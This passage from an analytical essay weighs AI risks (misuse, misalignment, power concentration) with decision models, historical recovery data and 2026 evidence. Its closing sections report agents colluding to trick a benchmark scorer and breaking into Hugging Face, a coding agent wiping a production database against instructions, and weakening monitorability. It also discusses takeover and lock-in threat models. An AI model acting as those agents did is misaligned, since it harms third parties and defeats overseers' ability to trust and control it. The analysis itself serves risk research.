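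Officials may refuse to put a number on something like lost self-government. In such cases, HM Treasury suggests calculating what the number would have to be for the decision to change, then saying whether that is likely. At a *p* of 0.4, the government should prefer licensing if abuse of the central project would be worse than 79 on a scale where the worst outcome is 100. Ministers may find it easier to say whether the harm is above or below 79 than to supply a figure.

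Changing one input at a time can miss a change in the preferred policy. Suppose *p* is 0.2 and the project's loss under abuse is 90. The central project remains best if only *p* rises, to 0.3, or only the loss rises, to 100. If both rise, the project's expected loss is 44 and licensing's is 43.25, so licensing becomes the preferred policy. This happens because calculating expected loss involves multiplying the two inputs.

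Analysts often make the mistake of changing only one input at a time. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) found inadequate methods in at least 57 of 280 papers, even after giving papers with unclear models the benefit of the doubt. Kozlova and Yeomans (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, found that researchers who put a price on flexibility also rely heavily on this method. These researchers study the kind of choice a developer faces when deciding whether to delay a release.

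### Sampling all the estimates

Testing every pair of inputs soon becomes impractical, and it still misses cases where three or more change together. A few scenarios can each change many inputs at once, but they do not show which of those inputs caused the result. In global sensitivity analysis, a computer draws values for all the inputs thousands of times, then measures how much each input contributed to the variation in the results.

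Among the methods Kozlova and Yeomans describe, Monte Carlo filtering is one of the most useful for choosing between policies. The analyst sorts the simulation runs into successes and failures and looks for inputs whose values differ between the two groups. Analysts using RAND's robust decision making similarly look for the conditions in which a plan fails.

Suppose the government draws *p* evenly from 0 to 1 and the project's loss under abuse from 60 to 100, and splits the remaining probability in any proportion between hard alignment and easy attacks. Wide distribution is best in about 52 per cent of cases, the central project in 40 per cent and licensing in the rest. If the government instead draws *p* from 0 to 0.6, the central project is best in 66 per cent of cases and wide distribution in only 19. Whoever sets the range for *p* can therefore strongly influence which policy comes out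 best.

Counting how often each policy is best also doesn't show how far behind the others are. When *p* can be anything from 0 to 1, licensing is seldom best, but its average loss is 43.75, compared with 42.5 for wide distribution and 50 for the central project.

A thorough sensitivity analysis may leave little to guide a decision. *sensobol* (2021), which introduces software for such analysis, lists "destructive honesty" among the reasons researchers avoid it: it may reveal so much uncertainty that the model is largely useless for making policy. That result is unwelcome to whoever built the model, but the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone measures it.

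### When an estimate is worth researching

Research on an estimate is worth funding only if a plausible answer would change the choice. The expected value of perfect information is the expected result of choosing after learning the truth, minus the expected result of choosing now. *A cost-effectiveness analysis of a preventive exercise program*, a study of cancer patients, explains that this value is therefore the most a decision-maker should pay to find out. Analysts can also calculate it for a single input while leaving the others uncertain.

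Suppose the government thinks *p* is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6. The average is 0.4, so without more information it should choose licensing, with an expected loss of 43.5. If it could learn *p* before choosing, it would choose the central project if *p* were 0.2, for a loss of 34, and wide distribution if *p* were 0.6, for a loss of 36. Its expected loss would then be 35, so learning *p* first would reduce the expected loss by 8.5 units.

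A study of coups that gave the right answer 80 per cent of the time would be worth about 3.1 units. If it were right less than two-thirds of the time, it would be worth nothing, because the government should choose licensing whatever the study found.

Learning *p* would also be worthless if the only possible values were 0.35 and 0.45, since licensing is best at both. With the original beliefs about *p*, it wouldn't help to learn whether the project's loss under abuse was 80 or 100, because the project's expected loss would be 44 or 52, and licensing has a lower expected loss than either. A funder with these beliefs should pay for research on how likely abuse is, not on how severe it would be. A funder who started with other beliefs might need to do the opposite.

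The Forecasting Research Institute measured something similar in its *Conditional Trees* study. Its researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three skilled forecasters and turned the interviews into 75 questions about future events. Eight forecasters then estimated how much knowing the answer to each question would change their view of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. On a scale where 100 per cent means as informative as knowing the outcome, the best question, on whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response, scored 6.34 per cent. The highest score among popular questions on existing forecasting sites was 0.28 per cent.

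These scores measure changes in belief, which may not change a decision. In the loss table, evidence that moved *p* from 5 to 25 per cent would not change the preferred policy, while evidence that moved it from 32 to 35 could. The questions were about extinction, so they are also a poor guide to what a government should find out about dictatorship.

Which evidence is useful depends on who has to be convinced. In its earlier project with people who disagreed about AI risk, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the concerned group would learn most from questions about alignment research, and the sceptics from the development of lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. A programme designed to answer one group's doubts could therefore fail to persuade the other. One question that mattered to both was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself and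 avoid being shut down.

### A simulation of power concentration

*Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a simulation to argue that AI is likely to produce a stable autocracy even if nobody plots a coup. LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its rule against text written or edited by a language model. The rejection isn't evidence about whether the argument is right, and the post is a good test case because its assumptions are unusually explicit.

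On one side of the simulation, AI companies' share of power grows with their technical lead, their market share and how much of the value of displaced human work they capture. An important setting, the "R&D feedback multiplier", determines how much a lead compounds as AI helps to develop better AI.

On the other side, society reacts. Unemployment makes people aware of the problem after about a year and a half, and legislation follows about two and a half years later. Meanwhile the companies spend more on lobbying, which weakens the laws that do pass:

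net reaction = strength of policy × (1 − elite capture)

In the simulation, a crisis begins when the companies' share of power reaches 60 per cent, in about 2031, 2038 or 2041 depending on which forecast of job losses the user selects. The net reaction at that point is below 8 per cent in every case, and under the main assumptions the chance to intervene ends around 2027. The author estimates a 55 to 65 per cent probability of a stable autocracy within 20 years, defined as ten or fewer entities holding more than 60 per cent of effective global economic power in a way that democratic means cannot reverse.

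The author concedes that the 60 per cent threshold is a modelling choice and would not be surprised if the dates were wrong by three to five years. The dates differ by ten years between the simulation's scenarios, so the forecast of job losses matters more than an error of three to five years would suggest.

Elite capture is probably the most important assumption. If laws reached full strength, the net reaction could stay below 8 per cent only if lobbying cancelled more than 92 per cent of their effect. If lobbying could never cancel more than half, the same laws would produce a net reaction of at least 50 per cent. The author calls this mechanism the least empirically grounded part of the model. The post cites a sevenfold rise in OpenAI's lobbying spending between 2023 and 2024, but spending does not directly measure influence, and it can grow very fast from a low base without lobbyists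 defeating every law.

The evidence that a lead compounds is also weak. The post cites METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which found that the length of tasks AI agents can complete has doubled about every seven months. But that trend describes AI as a whole, and if two companies both improve at that rate, the leader stays the same number of months ahead. The best open-weight models are also only months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, which is hard to reconcile with a rapidly growing lead.

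The 55 to 65 per cent chance of autocracy does not come from the simulation either. The author lists four things that might prevent a stable autocracy, with probabilities of 15, 10, 10 and 15 per cent. If each would prevent it and no two happened together, the chance of autocracy could be at most 50 per cent, so the figures are consistent only if some of these events overlap or would not always prevent it. The author describes the figures as rough and probably overconfident.

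The post's title compares concentration with misalignment, but its simulation does not model misalignment. The comparison comes from a separate argument that concentration needs fewer conditions, because nobody has to be malicious and AI that works as intended may even contribute to it. Needing fewer conditions does not by itself make concentration more likely, since one of them, that political reactions will be both too slow and too weak, is doubtful. The author accepts that competition between the United States and China might also prevent any one group from reaching the threshold.

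Someone who accepts the author's probability could still be unsure which policy to support. At a *p* of 0.6, the loss table favours wide distribution. But the author argues that open weights spread only the models, while computing power, data and capital stay concentrated. If so, wide distribution would protect people less well than the table assumes. If its loss under abuse is 40 instead of 10, its expected loss is 54, compared with 44 for licensing, and wide distribution becomes the best policy only when *p* reaches about 0.87. The post recommends limits on corporate lobbying, public ownership stakes in AI and regulators who can act without waiting for new laws.

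### Models that compare whole causes

Rethink Priorities released a more general model in 2023, which compares projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk. Users give a range for each input, and the model draws 150,000 sets of values from those ranges. Reducing existential risk had the highest long-term expected value on assumptions the developers found plausible. But when they allowed for a long future, the result switched between positive and negative between runs, and stabilized only after billions of draws.

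The result depended mostly on how long humanity's descendants survive and how fast they spread through space, and little on the value of each life. The result could change sign because a project in the model can backfire, and in a few runs a backfire destroys an enormous future. Much of the expected value therefore came from rare combinations of extreme inputs, which users are least able to justify.

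The model draws each input independently, and Rethink Priorities warns that a missing correlation could reverse the model's rankings. The loss table has the same weakness. Suppose *p* averages 0.32 and the project's loss under abuse averages 90. If the two are independent, the central project has an expected loss of 42.4, slightly lower than licensing's 43.3. But abuse may be worse in the same futures where it is more likely, for example because the courts have already lost their independence. If *p* is equally likely to be 0.12 with a loss of 80 or 0.52 with a loss of 100, both averages stay the same, but the project's expected loss rises to 44.4 and licensing becomes the better choice.

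The 2023 model cannot rank misalignment, misuse and power concentration, because it covers attempts to reduce the near-term risk of extinction and omits work on institutions, which would include most work against power concentration. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) focuses on AI and splits the risk of catastrophe into four component probabilities. Its authors knew of no expert estimates for any of the four, so they used illustrative scenarios, including one with a total risk of 0.01 per cent, and declined to make predictions.

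### Conclusions that survive a range of estimates

Some of the loss table's results hold if the only uncertain estimates are *p*, the central project's loss under abuse, and the split between the other two states. The central project is best whenever *p* is below about 0.21, even if its abuse would cause the largest loss on the scale. Wide distribution is best whenever *p* is above about 0.58, provided that abuse of the central project would cause a loss of at least 60. Between those values, the choice depends on the other two estimates. Both thresholds also depend on the rest of the table, as the change to wide distribution's loss showed.

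A measure can be worth having across a much wider range of estimates than the policy it belongs to. Suppose that independent oversight would cut the central project's loss under abuse from 90 to 60, but would slow its safety work and add 3 units of loss in the other two states. If *p* is the probability of abuse, the oversight is worthwhile when 30*p* is greater than 3(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 9 per cent. A minister who puts *p* at 10 per cent and one who puts it at 30 should both choose the central project and want the oversight. A third who puts it at 40 per cent would prefer licensing to the project as it stands, but would switch to the project if it had the oversight.

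Another option is to adopt measures that lower several risks at once. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect social measures that reduce both misalignment and misuse, such as better incentives for developers, to do more against misuse. They reason that laws and institutions could do little to restrain a sufficiently powerful AI that had already escaped human control and was trying to disempower humanity. People with different estimates could therefore agree to adopt such a measure and still disagree about how much to spend on it.

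## Recovery from mass-casualty attacks, dictatorship and AI takeover

A dictatorship that falls after ten years does far less harm than one that never falls, but a loss table gives both the same number. Likewise, an attack is much worse if humanity cannot recover from it. There is a good deal of historical evidence about recovery from mass death and from autocracy, but none about recovery from AI takeover, so any estimate for takeover depends on argument.

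### Recovery after mass death

The Black Death, the deadliest epidemic on record relative to population, killed about 40 per cent of Europe's people between 1347 and 1352. *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020) puts the death rate at around 50 per cent in Italy, 55 per cent in England, and 20 to 35 per cent in the Low Countries, Central Europe and Portugal. Wages and income per person rose afterwards, though the gains lasted only in some parts of Europe. *Pandemics and cities* finds that cities regained their earlier populations within two centuries on average, but some recovered much better than others.

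Europe recovered from the plague, but its old order did not return. Jedwab and colleagues link the plague to the end of serfdom in western Europe, weaker religious institutions and stronger states. Conditions for recovery were also unusually good, because the plague killed people but left buildings, tools and land untouched. It also struck unevenly. Trento lost about 80 per cent of its people and nearby Verona 45 per cent, while Milan lost relatively few.

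A worldwide collapse of civilisation has never happened, so Luisa Rodriguez estimated the risk of extinction from what survivors would need. If half of humanity died but roads, power lines and buildings survived, she thinks extinction within about a generation would be exceedingly unlikely. She thinks it would still be very unlikely if 90 per cent died and a nuclear winter followed, and fairly unlikely if 99.99 per cent died, leaving 800,000 people. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

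Leftover food and supplies would give survivors time to learn to feed themselves, and probably more than a billion people already live by subsistence farming. A population of 100 to 1,000 might be enough to repopulate the Earth. Rodriguez also considers contrary evidence, such as the Franklin expedition, whose hundred-odd members slowly died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the local Inuit did.

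Rodriguez's strongest argument is that survivors would live in many separate groups. If 8 million people survived in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group had a 99 per cent chance of dying out, the chance that all of them would die out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, it would be 45 per cent, but Rodriguez doubts that groups so large would almost always die out.

She describes the study as a first step, and spent only five to ten hours on how people would survive without modern food and water systems. She also leaves open whether survivors would rebuild an advanced civilisation or stagnate. Suppose they had a 90 per cent chance of rebuilding, but the new civilisation had only two-thirds of our chance of a good long-term future because less coal and oil would be within easy reach. The collapse would then have reduced the future's expected value by 40 per cent (1 −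 0.9 × 2/3), even though humanity survived.

### Why an engineered pandemic may differ

The figure of 1 in 3,000 assumes that each group's chance of survival is independent of what happens to the others. That is reasonable for a drought but not for a pathogen designed to reach everyone. If one disease had a 5 per cent chance of killing every group, the risk of extinction would be at least 5 per cent however many groups there were.

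Natural diseases also have limits that a designer might try to remove. Pneumonic plague kills more than 90 per cent of its victims, but so quickly that scholars doubt it can explain the Black Death. An attacker could look for a pathogen that spreads for weeks before anyone falls ill, release it in many cities at once, or release several pathogens together. Survivors might avoid one another for fear of infection. Rodriguez lists this avoidance among her main uncertainties about the 99.99 per cent case, because isolated groups could become too small to last.

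Medieval Europe had no effective medical response to plague, and quarantine by that name dates only from 1377. But modern governments can develop vaccines, close borders and isolate islands. An attacker would have to defeat all of these defences nearly everywhere to cause extinction.

Most mass-casualty attacks would fall far short of that. An attack that killed a million people would count as a catastrophe in the Delphi survey, but it would kill about one person in 8,000. Humanity as a whole would almost certainly recover, though the victims and their families would not. Permanent harm to humanity is more likely to come from a government keeping its emergency powers.

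### How long autocracies last

*New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) lists 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. It defines a regime as the rules that determine which group leaders come from and who influences policy, so one regime can have several leaders. On average, leaders were ousted after about seven years and regimes ended after about 14. Military regimes had about a 13 per cent chance of ending in any year, and monarchies about 2 per cent. At those rates, half of military regimes would be gone in five years and half of monarchies in 34.

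Geddes and colleagues found that more than half of the autocratic regimes that fell gave way to another autocracy, as when clerics replaced the Shah of Iran in 1979. Only about 45 per cent of leadership changes in autocracies ended the regime, and fewer than a quarter brought democracy. They also found preliminary evidence that democracy is less likely to follow when one person had wide control over policy, or when the regime fell to force. A dictator who relied on AI instead of a party or an officer corps would probably have such control.

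These durations depend on what counts as a new regime. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) uses a lower threshold and counts 925 autocratic regimes and democratic periods where Geddes and colleagues count 487. Its full data cover more than 1,900 regimes of every kind, including democracies and colonial governments, from 1789 to 2016.

Coups and changes guided by the rulers themselves were the most common endings in those data. Wars and popular uprisings also ended many regimes, while a leader's natural death was the rarest cause. Regime endings came in waves, with about a fifth of the world's regimes falling in 1848 but only 1 to 5 per cent a year between 1880 and the First World War. Coups were especially frequent in the 1960s and 1970s and have since become much rarer. They accounted for more than half of the roughly 145 irregular exits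 by leaders between 1945 and 2015, according to *Leadership Transitions and Survival*.

### Which exits AI could close

A regime is permanent only if nothing can end it. Suppose a regime has a 7 per cent chance of ending each year, which gives it an average life of about 14 years. Suppose also that coups account for 3 of those 7 percentage points, reform by the rulers for 2, war for 1 and revolt for 1. (This division is invented.) If AI prevented all coups, wars and revolts but left reform as likely as before, the regime would last 50 years on average. For it to last 1,000 years on average, the total chance of ending would have to fall to 0.1 per cent a year.

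*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes several ways AI could help a regime stay in power. It could process enough surveillance data to find dissenters, detect lies reliably, store and copy the regime, and let people make commitments that bind indefinitely. The paper recommends *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, as the best extended discussion. They argue that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of values without error, and to build institutions that pursued those values for millions of years or more.

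**Coups.** Once obedient AI had replaced soldiers and officials, plotters would have few people to win over, and reliable lie detection would expose any who remained. But someone would still have to instruct, update and repair the AI, and could turn it against the ruler. If five people share control, any of them may try to exclude the others. Rivalry within the regime would end only when one person had secure control of every important system, which is harder than replacing an army.

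**Death of the leader.** Very few regimes have ended because their leader died, so longer lifespans would remove only a rare way out. After extremists assassinated President Anwar Sadat of Egypt, Hosni Mubarak, a member of the same inner circle, replaced him and the regime continued. Succession still matters because a new leader may be kinder or more willing to reform. An AI trained to carry out the founder's wishes could prevent such a change even if the founder died at a normal age.

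Foreign armies can still overthrow a regime with advanced AI if they have comparable AI. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that without competing states its constitution could last for an extremely long time. Every regime in the historical data had foreign neighbours, so the data provide little evidence about a world government.

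**Popular revolt.** Surveillance would make a revolt harder to organise, and a government that no longer needed human workers or soldiers would have less to fear from one. Prosperity might also help the regime. Djuve and colleagues found that regimes were less likely to break down when incomes were high and the economy was growing quickly, and that poverty was strongly associated with regimes falling to an uprising. If AI made a country rich, its dictator might face few revolts even without much repression.

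**Reform from above.** Rulers who wanted to prevent any later reform could use AI to bind their successors. But AI might also make it safer for rulers to give up power. Among leaders of highly personal dictatorships, 69 per cent were exiled, imprisoned or killed by their opponents after losing office. Geddes and colleagues suggest that these leaders seldom negotiate an exit partly because their regimes lack lasting institutions that could enforce a promise of immunity. If AI could enforce that promise, more of them might leave.

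AI would therefore probably make dictatorships last longer, especially one with no foreign rivals. The claim that one could last for millions of years is much less certain. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky calls lock-in a weak point in his argument that this may be the most important century in history, and describes his main discussion of lock-in as "pretty hand-wavy". Governments haven't used AI for surveillance long enough for anyone to observe its effect over even the lifespan of an average regime.

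The difference between a national and a global dictatorship also matters for the merger of AI developers. If other countries kept comparable AI, a group that captured the merged project might gain a long dictatorship at home but would still have enemies abroad. If the merger gave the project a decisive lead over every other country, the group might have no enemies abroad. Estimates of the harm from power concentration should treat these outcomes separately.

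### Degrees of losing control to AI

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, reviewed 130 works for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They graded these by severity, meaning how many people suffer and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop further harm. This gave them three degrees:

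- Deviation causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain. Its upper limit is about $1.4 billion in damage, based on a US government threshold for a national-level event.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- Strict loss of control is as severe and permanent as an event can be, as in human extinction.

The grades help with disputes where people use the same words for very different events. One AI coding system wiped a company's production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. That could count as loss of control under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but not under the International AI Safety Report's definition, which requires that there be no clear path to regaining control.

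The taxonomy is less useful for measuring permanence. Stix and colleagues use the same economic estimate for severity and persistence, so no scenario can score high on one and low on the other. They also leave out gradual disempowerment of humanity because it is so uncertain. If an AI system took over all important decisions from humans but kept everyone comfortable, the economic damage might be small even though the loss of control could be permanent.

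*AI takeover and human disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) separates forms of harm that a single economic figure would combine. Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people, incapacitation means that people lose the ability to build good lives for themselves, and disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops. A human dictator could dominate and incapacitate almost everyone without disenfranchising humanity in this sense, because a human would still be making the decisions.

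Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI to gain extreme power, and that the case for expecting this is speculative. A less complete takeover might leave people with enough resources to recover. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly argues that partial losses of control happen in every complex system, and that people may be able to recover from one caused by AI if other systems can absorb the failure and rebuild. Reserves of food, working local governments and machines that run without AI could all help.

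A complete AI takeover, however, would probably leave fewer ways to recover than a dictatorship. AI systems do not age, and an AI that controlled the world would face no foreign army and would not need human soldiers or officials who might change sides. The most promising way to recover may be through rivalry between AI systems with different aims. Bales suggests that systems that cared about human flourishing might build safeguards for people against those that did not. But if none of the systems cared about human flourishing, they might reach a deal that ignored humans. If the takeover killed everyone, recovery would be impossible.

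### Whether human or AI takeover would be worse

How long a takeover lasts matters less if whoever is in charge rules well. Davidson, who co-wrote the report on AI-enabled coups, also wrote Forethought's note on why human takeover might be worse than AI takeover. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, and everyday life still does. Developers, by contrast, reward AI models for being helpful and honest, and can monitor them far more closely than any society monitors its members. When Davidson wrote the note in January 2025, he thought the models of the time were already kinder, more patient and more honest than people.

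The comparison that matters is between AI takeover and human takeover. An AI takeover would suggest that alignment had failed. Davidson thinks the failure might be partial, because developers could give an AI good values but fail to make it accept human control. A human takeover would probably select for people who are manipulative, self-absorbed or callous. Such people may also want revenge or enjoy cruelty, which Davidson considers less likely in an AI. He allows that a secure and immensely rich ruler would have fewer reasons to mistreat anyone.

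He also admits that AI values are harder to predict than human ones, so the worst AI values could be much worse than the worst human ones. Suppose we score values, with higher scores for better ones, and only those who score below 20 would seize power. Scores follow a bell curve, averaging 60 for AIs and 50 for humans. If the standard deviation is 40 for AIs and 15 for humans, the average AI that seizes power scores about −1 and the average human who does so scores about 14. The AI that takes over is then worse on average than the human who does, even though AIs in general have better values. If the standard deviation for humans is also 40, the average human who seizes power scores about −3, slightly worse than the AI.

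Davidson points out that this kind of cut-off is too simple, since seizing power depends more on a willingness to break rules than on long-term goals. Another reason he favours AI is that a human ruler might make enormous mistakes that a very capable AI would avoid, though a human who took good advice from AI might avoid them too.

Many readers of the LessWrong version of Forethought's note disagreed. One argued that good behaviour in training reveals almost nothing about a very capable AI's goals, because it would behave well until it had a chance to take over, whatever it wanted. Another pointed to experiments in which AI systems learned goals quite different from those their trainers intended. An AI with such goals might fill the future with things of no value to anyone. Davidson accepts part of this. Future models may get most of their training from automated tasks such as writing software,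 which reward productivity more than kindness, and he worries that AI trained this way could waste much of the future.

The critics also thought AI takeover was more likely than dictatorship to end in extinction. They argued that most of what people want, even power and admiration, involves other people, so a dictator would have a reason to keep some alive. One reader replied that past tyrants spared people partly because they needed help, that a ruler who could replace everyone with AI would not, and that no human has ever had that much power. One critic answered that even a terrible dictatorship leaves a chance of change that extinction rules out.

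Some critics expected a human ruler to be less powerful than an AI, as well as shorter-lived, because humans sleep, die and need allies. Others replied that someone with advanced AI might escape most of these limits. One reader thought a dictator would care mainly about nearby people, so distant parts of the universe might turn out well. Another thought a ruler who wanted to live as long as possible would take the distant resources too.

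The dispute depends largely on how difficult alignment is. If it is fairly easy, an AI that took over would probably have many good values, and Davidson's argument is strong. If it is difficult, the AI's goals could be almost anything, and most possibilities would be bad for humans. The kind behavior of early 2025 models is some evidence that alignment is fairly easy, but those models were too weak to take over. Neither side has evidence about how a ruler with complete power would behave, so the dispute gives little support for treating one kind of takeover as ten times worse than the other.

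### How values affect the ranking

Extinction is the only one of these outcomes that is certainly permanent. AI takeover arguably ranks next, above worldwide dictatorship, because people would have fewer ways to end it and it would be more likely to lead to extinction. However, the ranking of both depends on arguments about technology that does not yet exist. A dictatorship in one country is likely to be less permanent than either, and the evidence for that is much better. Mass-casualty attacks are the least permanent for humanity as a whole, unless they kill nearly everyone or lead to one of the other outcomes.

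The most permanent outcome is not necessarily the worst. Suppose a pandemic kills a tenth of humanity and each victim would otherwise have lived another 40 years, an average loss of four years per person alive beforehand. A worldwide dictatorship that made each year of life a tenth less worth living would take 40 years to do the same harm, assuming a steady population. The pandemic would therefore be almost three times as bad as a dictatorship that fell after 14 years, while a dictatorship that lasted 1,000 years would be 25 times as bad as the pandemic.

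In that calculation, extra years of life could make up for lost freedom. People who value self-government for its own sake may reject that exchange. Others who care most about preventing suffering might fear a cruel and lasting human dictatorship more than extinction, as one of the LessWrong commenters did.

80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* explains Derek Parfit's argument that extinction would be a much greater tragedy than the deaths of even 99 per cent of people, because it would also prevent all later generations from existing. Someone who accepts this should worry about an engineered pandemic mainly for its small chance of killing everyone. But someone who also cares about what the future contains may see little difference between extinction and survival under an AI that uses nearly all resources for something worthless. For that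 person, the new ruler's goals matter most in a takeover by either a dictator or an AI.

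## What observed AI systems show about the order of the risks

AI already helps people break into computers, but it does not yet run any country's army. If the three risks arrive at different times, a government might do best to focus on misuse now and shift to misalignment and power concentration as AI advances. Whether that would work depends on the order in which the risks arrive and how long the safeguards take to build.

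### Four stages of capability

The stages below are defined by what AI can do rather than by date.

| What AI can do | Risks that become possible | Safeguards people could still add |
|---|---|---|
| Help with dangerous tasks | A small group carries out an attack that it lacks the skill for | Refusals, checks on users, software fixes, vaccines, DNA screening |
| Act alone for long periods | Agents do damage while pursuing an unintended aim, and attackers need fewer accomplices | Isolated test environments, monitoring, pauses in training |
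| Do most AI research | A misaligned system shapes its successors, or a company pulls far ahead or plants a secret loyalty | Outside auditors with access to internal models, limits on what AI researchers may change |
| Run much of government, the military and the economy | A coup needs little human help, or people lose control for good | Few, unless laws and independent AI systems are already in place |

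Safeguards get harder to add because the people who would have to accept them become more powerful. A developer can make a model refuse a new kind of request without anyone else's agreement. Once AI runs an army, whoever controls that AI may be able to reject any new check on it. Open-weight models are an exception because their developers cannot add safeguards even at the first stage.

In the simplest version of the sequence, misuse comes first, then misalignment, then power concentration. The evidence from 2026 supports only part of this.

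### Misuse and the open-weight lag

The evidence on misuse is strongest in cybersecurity, where testers can watch a model carry out an attack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks for models to attack, including one that would take a human expert about 20 hours to get through. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI reports that two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since its tests began. The networks have no active defenders, so a model that succeeds in them might still fail against a well-guarded target.

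In biology, tests mostly measure what a model knows and whether it will answer. AISI had tested more than 30 models by December 2025 and concluded that they far surpassed PhD-level experts in aspects of chemistry and biology, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). AISI's testers could still get around every model's safeguards, though it took them longer with newer models. The non-profit SaferAI later tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model was a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks and refused none of the dangerous tasks, as The Next Web reported in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. But a model that answers questions well may not be able to guide a novice through laboratory work, so these results don't show how much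 more likely a biological attack has become.

AISI estimates that open-weight models trail by four to seven months in cyber capabilities, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months on its *Open-weight models* page. The two used different tests, so the lag has not necessarily grown since July. In general capability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in early 2026. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

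The lag between closed and open models limits what a restriction on open weights can achieve. Suppose a new closed model has a dangerous capability that defenders need 18 months to prepare for, and each month that attackers have it before defenders are ready adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. If the developer releases the weights at once, the total is 1.8 points. If the developer keeps them closed and a foreign open-weight model catches up after six months, attackers have the capability for only 12 of those months, and the total is 1.2 points. The restriction removes a third of the added risk if defenders start preparing immediately, but none if they wait for the open model to appear.

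Once the foreign model has caught up, the restriction no longer protects against that capability, but it may still be concentrating power. If the restriction makes an equally bad dictatorship 0.02 points more likely each month, it does more harm than good after 30 months. A rule that covered only the newest models would avoid much of that harm and still give six months of protection against each new capability.

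A six-month lag helps most where defenders work quickly. It gives them all the time they need if they can fix a software flaw in three months, but shortens the period of exposure by only a twentieth if a defence against engineered viruses takes ten years. Restricting one country's open-weight models therefore helps least against biological attacks, which are the main reason many people want restrictions.

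Even in cybersecurity, defenders have to use the time to get fixes onto people's computers, not just to publish them. In October, Epoch AI reported that another open-weight model, GLM 5.3, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 for each of six releases.

Attackers can also make up for an older model by spending more. Lyptus Research measures a model's offensive cyber skill by how long the tasks it can manage would take a human. The Decoder reports that this length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024 for the best models, and that open models trail by about the same time, so they can manage tasks about half as long. But when the researchers raised the budget of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex from two million tokens (small pieces of text) to ten million, the length of task it could manage rose from 3.1 hours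 to 10.5 hours. At the recent rate, that is about ten months of progress. If open models gain as much from a larger budget, an attacker who spent five times as much could more than make up for the lag. The open models that AISI tested were also much cheaper to run than the closed ones it compared them with.

Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the dispute about restricting Mythos no longer matters because open-weight models have advanced. He is right about capabilities that open models already have. AISI does not know whether open models will repeat the jumps of April 2026, so restrictions could still delay the spread of the newest capabilities.

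### Misalignment in agents that work alone

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research examined about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the benchmark, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

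The agents cooperated for days on an aim their developer did not intend, and they harmed another company. But they were trying to pass a test, not to take power, and they only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Some joined the attack to get login credentials or shared infrastructure, which fits the argument that resources help with almost any goal. The incident makes a large accident caused by autonomous agents more plausible, but it is much weaker evidence that a more capable system would try to take over.

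METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. AISI reports in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that agents took sustained action against real people during one of its own cyber tests.

Both organisations were still able to add safeguards afterwards. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened the agents' internet access, added real-time monitoring and then resumed most of its work. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). So far this fits the sequence, because people noticed the problem while they could still stop the agents and repair the damage.

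Checking AI's work may become harder. Developers now commonly use one AI system to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, used AISI's tests of new models to track the properties that make this monitoring possible. They found that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) argues that oversight is especially important because nobody has solved alignment. If the trend continues, AI could take over most AI research when people are less able to check its work than they are today.

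The stages are also overlapping. In July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. This falls far short of a model altering its successor's training, but a model would have to do that in the same infrastructure.

### Signs of concentration inside AI companies

Power concentration is harder to observe than a break-in. Three indicators could show whether a few companies are increasing their lead over everyone else: how much computing power they control, how far their internal models are ahead of public ones, and how much of their research they automate with AI.

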